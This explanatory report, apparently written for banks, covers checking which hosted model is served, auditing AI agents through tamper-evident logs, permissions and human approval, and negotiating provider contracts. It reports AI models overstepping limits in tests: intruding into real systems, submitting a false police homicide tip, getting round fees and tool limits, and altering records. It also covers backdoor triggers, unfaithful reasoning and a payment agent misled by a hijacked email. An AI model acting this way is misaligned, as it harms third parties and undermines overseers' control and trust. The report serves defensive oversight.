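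| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 88.4% on school maths problems, and its quantised copy 87.5% | Recognise the benchmark questions and send them to the real model |
| Compare groups of answers, as Gao and colleagues do | No better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy | Substitute only some of the time |
| Compare the probabilities the model gives each token | The strongest signal from software, though hardware and other software also shift the numbers | Stop showing the probabilities |
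| Run the model on hardware that proves what it loaded | About 3% lower throughput under heavy load | Decline to offer it |

Earlier researchers concluded that no software method reliably exposes a provider determined to cheat. Researchers have since studied resellers that divert only some requests to a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an inexpensive test that detects this substitution and estimates the share of requests diverted.

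The risk of outright fraud looks greatest with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one unofficial reseller that advertised GPT-5 at the official price while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A bank is unlikely to buy from such a company knowingly, but its software vendor might, so the bank should ask the vendor how it gets access to the model.

### Watching a closed model for changes

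All these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has one for their closed models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services* that a customer of a closed model can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. That detects change but can't show that the model was the right one to begin with. A bank that can reach the same version both directly and through a cloud platform can also compare the two routes, although this would miss a change that affected both.

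The cheapest way to watch a service for changes uses token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs $0.14 a year per service, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' test, and it detects smaller changes. Tracking four services on Microsoft's Azure for a combined 1.6 years revealed two likely changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Anthropic's didn't when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

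*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. The method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it produces. The paper reports testing the method on 131 services, at a thirtieth of the cost of other text-only methods. But the method requires setting the temperature as low as possible, which Anthropic's latest interface no longer allows. A bank that uses Claude through that interface has to compare whole answers or rerun its acceptance cases.

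Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A bank that tests every week at 5% significance should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing has changed. To reduce them, it can use a stricter threshold, as Gao and colleagues did with 1%, or repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

### Could the provider prove which model answered?

Providers could use hardware attestation to give customers evidence of which model is running. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip, which computes a short fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key built in by the manufacturer, and the customer checks the signature. A customer of a closed model can then tell whether the weights are the same as last month's, though the fingerprint alone doesn't show whether they are those of Fable 5.2. An auditor who had tested the model inside the company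 could also publish the fingerprint of the version tested, so that customers would know whether the findings apply to the model they use.

The technology for attestation mostly exists, but customers still can't get it for the models they most want. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offered attestation for answers from its hosted models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service. The paper estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. That may be optimistic for Claude, which Anthropic serves on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips as well as Nvidia's. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the current method depends on particular Nvidia-style secure processors and doesn't extend to Trainium or TPUs. Customers would also have to trust the chip maker.

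Song's alternative relies on mathematics instead of the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights and hidden instructions without revealing them. After each answer, it produces a proof that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth requires about 6.6 times the computing resources for each proof. Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and frontier models are far larger. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a lighter scheme that adds less than 1% to the running time of LLaMA2, an open-weight model from 2023.

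Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for rented models and found that every hardware or cryptographic protection against the provider needs the provider's cooperation, so a bank can't adopt one alone. Large customers and supervisors could ask providers for attestation.

### Faults that the provider didn't notice

An honest provider can also serve worse answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. One began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic increased that share on 29 August, and it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. Another fault made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler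 that prepares code for Google's chips, sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word.

Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell these complaints from the usual ones and began investigating only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, but did not mark the incident resolved in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), until 17 September. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Pinning the model version would not have protected a customer, because it keeps the model the same but not the servers and software that run it.

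A bank's own tests would probably have missed the misrouting for most of August. If it had sent 1,000 test cases directly to Anthropic in mid-August, about eight would have reached the wrong servers. Suppose those servers raised the error rate from 3% to 23%. The bank would have expected fewer than two extra mistakes on top of the usual 30. If it had run the same test during the worst hour, it would have expected 32 extra mistakes, enough to notice. On Bedrock, the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of requests, so a customer there had even less chance of seeing it.

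The stray characters were much easier to catch. A short program that checks every answer for unexpected alphabets would have found them without any statistics, and Anthropic has since added such a check before it deploys changes. Checks on live work also cover far more cases than a test set. If analysts normally overrule 3% of 2,000 drafts a day, the bank should see about 60 overruled drafts daily, give or take eight. A rise to 80 would stand out within a day or two, but only if the analysts still read the drafts critically.

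The closest case from 2026 affected Anthropic's own products, not the underlying model service. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse between March and April.

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
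| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | The assistant became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

A bank needs to test the product its staff use. If its programmers used Claude Code, daily tests of the same models through Anthropic's programming interface could have missed problems in the product. The same applies to bought software, where a vendor can change the default reasoning effort for its customers, as ServiceNow did with GPT-5 Mini. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit reasoning effort without a trusted copy of the model. Small drops in performance are also hard to confirm. If a model's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a bank would need about 2,900 cases per version to detect the change at the usual statistical thresholds.

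Public notices can be too vague to help. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a potential issue, but it didn't at first say whether the model's answers had become worse or only slower. A bank with 100 saved cases could have run them within minutes to find out whether performance had dropped sharply.

Providers may also weaken answers on purpose without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the model card that Anthropic published with Fable 5 in June. The card described safeguards that would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and said they "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect 0.03% of developers. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, worried that they would also affect ordinary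 companies, because it is unclear what counts as frontier development. These safeguards are unlikely to affect the fraud desk, but a bank team that trains its own models has more reason to be careful, because it could not easily distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

### Why questions and answers aren't enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send questions and read answers will miss too much. An auditor with access to the model's weights and internal activity can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behavior, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it to see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. With the developer's documents, code, training data and internal test results, the auditor can also examine how the developer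 built the model and decide where to look for problems.

If someone had tampered with a model's training so that one odd phrase in a payment reference made it approve any payment, the bank could run millions of ordinary cases without discovering it. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which planted behaviour of this kind survived standard safety training. An auditor with access to the weights might still miss a hidden trigger, but could use methods that don't depend on guessing the phrase.

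Developers have long worried that deeper access would leak their secrets, and Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards against that. Assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows that such arrangements are practical, at least for a few trusted organisations, but ordinary customers have gained little from them. A bank that runs an open-weight model can examine its internals, but most banks lack the specialists to do so.

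The argument is weaker against the bank's own acceptance test, because estimating how often the model wrongly holds a payment mainly takes good cases and honest counting. Access to the weights would add little. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which is another reason to give more weight to results from live alerts than to those from an obvious set of test questions.

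## Which records and permissions make the organisation's own use auditable?

A bank can test a model to learn how often the model makes mistakes, but to find out what happened when a particular payment went wrong, it needs records made at the time. The provider can't supply most of these records. It sees prompts and answers, which it may delete after a month, but not which employee approved a payment or what limit the bank's payment system enforced.

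### A supplier payment that went to a criminal

Suppose the bank's accounts department pays suppliers through an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as email and databases. On 3 March the agent processes an invoice for £48,200 from the firm that cleans the branches. It finds a recent email from the firm's account giving new bank details, but a criminal has taken over the account. The agent updates the supplier record, checks the invoice against the order and asks an employee to approve the payment. The employee approves it and the agent releases the money. On 14 April the cleaning firm rings to ask why nobody has paid.

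| Record | What the investigator finds | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The agent moved to a new version on 1 March | Could the new version be at fault, and which other payments did it handle? |
| Instructions | "Confirm new bank details before paying", with no word on how | Did the agent break a clear rule, or did nobody write one? |
| Input | A genuine invoice for £48,200 | Did the fraud start with the invoice? |
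| Retrieved documents | The criminal's email, which mentions a phone call confirming the new details | Where did the new account number come from? |
| Output | "Invoice matches order. Bank details confirmed." | What did the approver read? |
| Tool calls | A mailbox search, an edit to the supplier record, an order check and a payment | Did the agent confirm anything before writing "confirmed"? |
| Permissions in force | The agent could edit supplier records and release up to £50,000 | Why did no other system stop the payment? |
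| Human approval | One employee approved after nine seconds, from the summary alone | Did anyone have a fair chance of catching the fraud? |
| Later corrections | Staff restored the old account number on 14 April and recovered £11,000 | Is the supplier record safe now, and how much did the bank lose? |

Several people contributed to this loss, including whoever wrote the vague instruction and whoever gave one agent permission both to change an account number and to pay into that account. If the bank had kept only the approval, the investigator would probably blame the approver, the only person named in the file.

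Retrieved documents are easy to lose because mailboxes and supplier records keep changing. A link to the supplier record would now show the corrected account number, so the log needs to include a copy of what the agent read on 3 March.

The record of permissions should come from the systems that enforce them, because the instructions given to a model can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. An investigator who read only the instructions would have concluded that the intrusions were impossible.

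### Why not run the model again, or ask it?

If the investigator gives the agent the same invoice again, the mistake may not recur. An agent that makes it one time in 20 will pass a single rerun 95% of the time. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because servers process requests in batches and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the servers are, slightly changes the arithmetic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, 2025) reports that one prompt, sent to an open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting, produced 80 different answers. A bank cannot record how busy the provider's servers were on 3 March, and by the time it investigates, the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model.

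Asking the agent why it paid isn't much better. The agent writes its explanation like any other text, without a reliable view of the computation that led to the payment. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often, but a bank shouldn't base a finding on that possibility.

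The log should still include the agent's explanation, because an investigator can check parts of it against other records. In this case, the agent wrote that the bank details were confirmed, but the tool calls show that it had not confirmed them.

Reruns are more informative when the investigator changes one thing at a time. To see whether the email's sentence about a phone call mattered, the investigator could run the case 100 times with the sentence and 100 without. If the agent pays 90 times with the sentence and 10 times without it, the sentence very probably had an effect. The investigator needs the saved instructions and documents, and access to the same version, to run this test. Anthropic did something similar after the intrusions, editing a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while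 acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so a belief that the setting was simulated can't fully explain its actions.

### Making the log hard to alter

Someone may want to alter the log after an expensive mistake, and an agent might alter it too. Anthropic's published case studies of models working against their users' instructions include altered records and a mislabelled transcript. The agent therefore shouldn't write its own log or be able to edit it. A separate program can record each of the agent's requests as it passes them to the agent's tools.

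A chain of hashes then makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, the slightest change gives a different one, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text that matches. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it (the plus sign means joining the two texts):

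F₁ = hash(entry 1)

F₂ = hash(F₁ + entry 2)

F₃ = hash(F₂ + entry 3)

Suppose entry 1 is the agent's summary, entry 2 is the approval, given after nine seconds, and entry 3 is the payment. If a manager changes "nine seconds" to "nine minutes", entry 2 no longer produces F₂. The manager can replace F₂ with a new value, but then F₃ and every later fingerprint are wrong.

A computer can recalculate all the fingerprints in moments, so the chain alone won't stop someone who controls the whole log from altering it undetected. The bank should send the latest fingerprint every evening to someone outside the department, such as its external auditor. In April the auditor recalculates the chain up to 3 March and compares the result with the fingerprint it received that evening. The auditor doesn't need to hold any payment details in the meantime.

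The chain can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or that an event was never logged. To find missing entries, the auditor has to compare the log with a record the department doesn't control, for example by checking that every payment on the bank statement has a matching entry.

### The false police tip, and how long it took to notice

Even a perfect log is of little use if nobody reads it in time. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. One test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a police tip through the form there, claiming to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic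 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

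Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four kinds:

- using a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting round a token or a fee to reach data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

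The damage was small, but the delay is a bad sign for other organisations. Anthropic built the model, ran the test and employs specialists in this kind of failure, yet it took ten weeks to notice. A bank that samples its agents' logs once a quarter should expect to do worse. An automatic alert whenever an agent submits a form to an outside website would have caught the tip that night. The alert would also have produced many false alarms in this test, which sent a model to random websites. It would produce fewer for a payment agent, which has few good reasons to fill in outside forms.

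A bank needs a complete list of its agents and where each one's logs are, because a search of old logs can miss incidents in any logs it leaves out. When Anthropic looked for intrusions in July, it reviewed about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four.

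Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that its new tools blocked every disclosed case when Anthropic tested them. This result is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the tools would block behaviour nobody has seen yet.

### What the agent may do

Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told reporters in July that the task is increasingly governing what authority AI agents have and which actions need approval (Fortune, 2026). Tighter permissions in the accounts department would have prevented the loss, even with the same model and the same email.

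Each agent should have an account that no person or other agent uses. If the agent had worked through an employee's login, the payment system would show that the employee sent £48,200 to a criminal. Separate accounts also let the bank cut off one agent while the others keep working.

The agent should have only the access its task requires. It needs to read invoices and propose payments, but not to edit account numbers. The criminal's email would have failed if only an employee could change account details, after ringing the phone number already on file. The bank must also consider which credentials the agent could find. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the October cases, Claude Mythos 5 found valid access tokens in the settings file for a local government's online property map and used them to query the map's server directly. Similarly, if a bank leaves passwords in a shared folder, any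 agent that can read the folder can use them.

The bank should cap the agent's daily total, the number of payments and the amount going to new accounts, as well as the size of each payment. With only a £50,000 limit on each payment, the agent could make 20 payments of £49,000 and lose £980,000 in an afternoon. The payment system has to enforce these caps, because a model can misinterpret a limit in its instructions or act to get round it.

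A person should approve any step that is hard to undo before the agent takes it. The bank can also make a step easier to undo. For example, it could hold the first payment to any changed account for 24 hours and notify the supplier through its old contact details, which would give the real supplier a day to object.

Staff need a way to stop the agent. Revoking its credentials prevents new actions, but payments it has already scheduled may still go out, so the stop procedure must cancel those too. Some stops can be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The accounts department could use a simpler trigger, such as three payments to recently changed accounts within an hour. This trigger will sometimes stop the agent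 unnecessarily, but paying a few suppliers a day late costs much less than sending money to fraudsters.

### Can one person check 300 payments a day?

An employee who approves 300 payments in a seven-hour day without breaks has 84 seconds for each. Bad payments are harder to spot because most payments are fine. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found far fewer misses when people could correct a hasty answer, which is another argument for holding risky payments after approval. Later experiments with more realistic bags still found frequent misses.

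A machine's wrong recommendation can also mislead the person reviewing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

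The laboratory volunteers weren't approving payments, and real approvers may have more at stake. But approvers face both rare errors and a recommendation that is nearly always right, so the results are worrying. If one in 200 of the agent's proposals is bad, an approver who reviews 300 a day sees one or two bad ones. Missing 30% of them would let a bad payment through about every other day.

The bank would do better to let the payment system release routine payments to long-established accounts, within strict limits, and to check a sample afterwards. If that left each approver with 20 payments to new or changed accounts, they would have 21 minutes for each. The screen should show the old and new account numbers and the email that prompted the change, and it should hide the agent's recommendation until the approver has recorded a view. Nobody would look at most routine payments before they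 went out, but the earlier arrangement, with 84 seconds for each payment, offered less protection than it appeared to.

The bank can test its approvers much as it tested its fraud analysts, this time by mixing in fake bad payments that the system will never send. If approvers catch 70 out of 100 fake payments, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 80%. If that is too low, the bank should reduce the workload or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

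### Who answers for the agent?

One named person should own each use of a model. The payment agent's owner should be the head of payments, not the engineers who built it, because the owner decides what the agent may do and answers for the results. A new model version, a rewritten instruction, an extra tool or a higher limit can each mean that earlier tests no longer apply, so someone who didn't propose the change should look at the test results before approving it, and the log should name both people. When the vendor makes the change, someone at the bank has to receive the notice and have the power to suspend the agent until the bank has repeated its tests. Anyone on the payments desk should be able to stop the agent, but only the owner should restart it.

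The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to document how they have configured an AI service and who is responsible for auditing each part of the supply chain. It also advises them to follow up critical findings in a provider's audit reports and check that the fix addresses the risk to their own use. Customers can easily neglect this check because the provider will regard the finding as closed once it has fixed its own systems.

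The bank also needs to decide in advance who tells customers and regulators, because the deadlines are short. Under DORA, a bank must send its supervisor a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. One lost payment of £48,200 would be very unlikely to qualify, but the same fault in hundreds of payments might. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the police tip, and said it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. A bank would have to report a major incident long before finishing its review, so whoever reports it needs the authority to say that the bank doesn't yet know the cause.

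### How long to keep the records, and who may hold them

The AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk uses, which probably don't include paying suppliers. Six months is also too short as a general rule. The cleaning firm complained after six weeks, but the fourth intrusion at Anthropic happened in January and came to light in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence by then. In England, a customer normally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

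However, data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. If the bank puts only the fingerprint of each document in a hash chain and stores the text elsewhere, it can later delete the text without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to each text before hashing, or someone could recover a short text by guessing. The bank might, for example, keep full documents for two years and the amounts, versions and approvals for six. The log also holds customers' details and the bank's methods for spotting fraud in one place, so few people should be able to read it, and the bank should record who does.

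Zero data retention is compatible with all this, because it concerns only the provider's copy. A bank can forbid the provider to store anything and still keep a complete log of its own. Zero retention does conflict with the provider's wish to keep evidence of misuse, which is why Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 in June 2026. Many regulated customers found this difficult. As Anthropic later acknowledged, each additional company that holds their data requires them to notify their own customers, revise contracts and check another set of storage rules.

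In August OpenAI was testing a system with early customers that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September Anthropic offered storage in the customer's own cloud account. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, since 30-day retention remains the default and Anthropic's temporary exemption is for eligible customers' own internal applications.

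A bank that accepts this offer has to read the misuse warnings itself, and it should send them to more than one team in case a recipient is the one misusing the model. Monitoring data also can't replace the bank's audit trail. By 14 April, a 30-day store would no longer have held the prompts from 3 March, and it would never have recorded that the approver took nine seconds.

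## What can a contract secure?

The bank can use a log to show that a model failed, but it needs a contract to make the provider pay for the failure or give warning of the next one. A frontier provider's standard terms do little to require either. They protect the bank's data fairly well and cover claims that the model infringed someone's copyright or patent, but they contain much less about keeping the service running.

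Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. Several clauses that ConductAtlas quotes from it also appear in the version OpenAI used from May 2025, including the exclusion of lost profits and the customer's right to leave if the service gets materially worse.

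| What a critical operation needs | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025, with data addendum of January 2026 | How a large bank might close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | None in the main terms, but audit reports are available | Latest audit report once a year, and a yearly audit limited to personal data | Negotiable, or coverable by a pooled audit |
| Notice of model changes | None in the main terms (a separate policy gives 60 days before retirement) | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Negotiable |
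| Notice of incidents | None in the main terms | Breaches of personal data only | Negotiable |
| Uptime | No promise of uninterrupted service | Service must match its documentation, with no uptime figure | Negotiable, but a fallback matters more |
| Limits on use of its data | No training on customers' content | No use to improve services unless the customer agrees | Little gap |
| Control over subcontractors | May suspend service if its own vendor cuts it off | 30 days to object to a new company handling personal data | Coverable by a second supplier |
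| Freedom to use the model for the task | Usage policy, and no building of competing products | Usage policies, with extra limits on health products | Coverable by choosing another model |
| Protection from suspension | Five broad grounds, and no liability for losses | Legal duty, breach of terms or security emergency | Notice is negotiable, and a fallback covers legal bans |
| Cover for claims by outsiders | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Partly coverable by insurance |
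| Compensation | Up to 12 months' fees | Up to 12 months' fees, with a few exceptions | A higher cap is negotiable, full compensation is neither |

### Notice and suspension

OpenAI's clause on changes is hard to use. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI emails the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving. The fraud desk might need thousands of cases to confirm a small rise in errors, and four months to approve another model. It would have to decide whether to leave before it knew how much worse the model had become, and leaving would be its only remedy. The bank would do better with a promise that the old version will keep running for six months after OpenAI's email.

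Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but it may end the whole contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. The bank therefore can't rely on the 60 days unless its own contract guarantees them. Anthropic may also suspend a customer's service if providing it "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". A large customer might get that ground removed, or get a few days' warning before a suspension.

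A contract cannot override a legal ban on providing a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from American users, so it switched the model off worldwide, as HSF Kramer (2026) recounts. The law firm advises businesses to review their contracts and contingency plans for a sudden loss of access.

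Standard contract terms don't cover many of the incidents that matter to the fraud desk. OpenAI (2025) promises to report breaches of personal data "without undue delay", which EU and UK law already requires of companies that process such data for others. That promise doesn't cover a fault that only makes answers worse, like the misrouted Claude requests of August 2025, because it isn't a data breach. The bank should ask for notice within hours of any fault that may have affected the answers it received, because it needs that information to meet its own reporting deadlines.

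A provider's terms may rule out a hospital's project entirely. OpenAI's *Service Terms* forbid customers to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. Terms can also change during a project. In September 2026 OpenAI added disclaimers and limitations for its financial products, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic emails customers when it updates its terms, and most updates bind them 30 days later, so a bank using its models needs someone to read these emails.

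A bank that buys through a cloud platform may have two contracts for one service. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Anthropic, 2024) and on Google's Vertex AI (Anthropic, 2024) were both agreements between Anthropic and the customer. The bank should check that any uptime promise from the cloud company covers the model's answers as well as the platform. Otherwise each company may be able to treat an outage as the other's responsibility.

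### Audits, alone or in a pool

Under OpenAI's data addendum, a customer may inspect the company once a year, at the customer's expense, to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as agreed. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead. The bank couldn't use this right to find out how OpenAI tests an update or how quickly OpenAI could recover from an attack.

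Providers have a fair reason to resist broader audit rights. If 1,000 customers each sent three auditors for a week every year, about 60 auditors would be in the building at any time, and each would be a security risk.

In a pooled audit, several customers appoint one team. For example, 30 banks could agree on a list of questions, sign one confidentiality agreement with the provider and split the £900,000 cost, paying £30,000 each. Every bank would receive the full report and decide what the findings meant for its own operations. European financial firms have examined cloud companies this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which audited Google Cloud in 2020. A pooled audit works better for things all the customers share, such as the provider's recovery tests, than for one bank's unusual setup. Competitors who audit together must also avoid exchanging sensitive information about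 prices or plans.

A third-party report such as a SOC 2 takes less effort still, but the provider decides what it covers. In the contract, the bank could ask for the right to have availability added to next year's report, to see how the provider will fix the problems the auditors found, and to send its own auditors if the report leaves a serious question open. EU rules let financial firms use pooled audits and third-party reports, but a firm can't rely on reports alone indefinitely for a critical function.

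The bank also needs permission to show the reports to its supervisor. OpenAI treats them as confidential but allows disclosures that the law requires, which might not cover sharing them in response to an informal request.

### A two-day failure and a twelve-month cap

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fraud desk's model costs 10p per alert, so 2,000 alerts a day cost £200, or £73,000 a year. The service then fails for two days. At 25 minutes a case without drafts, the 60 analysts clear 1,008 payments a day, which leaves 1,984 waiting by the second evening. If each of those costs the bank £150 in complaints, compensation and lost business, the failure costs £297,600. After the model returns, the desk needs almost four more days to clear the backlog.

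With a cap of twelve months' fees, the bank could recover at most £73,000, about a quarter of its loss. But under Anthropic's standard terms the provider would probably owe nothing, because it doesn't promise uninterrupted service. The terms also exclude liability for lost business and the cost of a replacement service. To dispute this, a British bank would have to spend 45 days trying to settle and then go to a single arbitrator in Dublin.

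An uptime commitment would help a little. A two-day outage in a 30-day month leaves uptime at 93.3%. If the contract refunded the whole month's fee whenever uptime fell below 95%, the bank would get back £6,000.

OpenAI's May 2025 terms remove the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality duties, the customer can also claim indirect losses, but only up to the cap. The customer must cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider brings a claim related to an application the customer built, and because the cap doesn't apply to this duty, the customer can owe far more than the cap. If the house buyer whose deposit the bank froze sued OpenAI over the bank's fraud assistant, the bank might have to cover all of OpenAI's costs.

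Caps are low partly because providers have bargaining power, but also because fees are small compared with the value of what customers do with the answers, and one fault can affect every customer on the same day. If 1,000 banks each lost £297,600, a provider that had promised full compensation would owe about £298 million, after charging them a total of £400,000 for the two days. It would have to raise its prices to cover that risk, and customers who only use the service to draft press releases would probably pay part of the increase.

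Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, argues that a contract compensates a customer only after the damage, and that only options protect it in the meantime. Sweeney's example is a database supplier, Oracle, that in 2011 stopped developing software for a type of HP server that many companies relied on. HP had an agreement with Oracle that a court enforced, but the ruling came in August 2012, about 17 months after Oracle's announcement.

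Sweeney is right about money, but a contract can also give the bank time to move, through a longer notice period or a promise to keep an old version running. A bank with limited bargaining power should negotiate for those terms before a higher cap, because even doubling the cap would raise it to only £146,000.

### Who can negotiate?

The fraud desk, at £73,000 a year, is unlikely to negotiate anything by itself. According to Redress Compliance's *GenAI contract renewal strategy 2026*, OpenAI and Anthropic usually start negotiating at about $10 million. Redress sells negotiation advice, so it has some incentive to make the task sound hard. But judging by the figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, only a little over 100 firms may have reached that level with Anthropic in the year to June. The bank should therefore negotiate once for all its departments and ask for the fraud desk's terms as part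 of that deal.

Reports from autumn 2026 show customers winning some better terms, mainly on price. Palazzolo's *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* describes many accounts of big customers renegotiating annual contracts at a time when sellers usually press them to commit to more. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* found that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts once customers had used everything they had bought.

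According to Parekh's summary of that report, the discount is about 15%, so a customer that loses it pays about 18% more for further use (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Parekh also writes that OpenAI gives customers until the end of the following month to agree a new deal, while the big cloud companies typically extend the discount to extra spending. Buying through a cloud platform can therefore lower the price, even if it makes it less clear who is responsible for an outage.

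Customers can also threaten to leave. Parekh reports that CodeRabbit, a code-review company, replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as its main supplier within six months. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to cheaper models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Quartz (2026).

Few banks could follow them quickly. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. Having a tested second model as a fallback also helps a bank negotiate, because it makes a threat to leave more credible.

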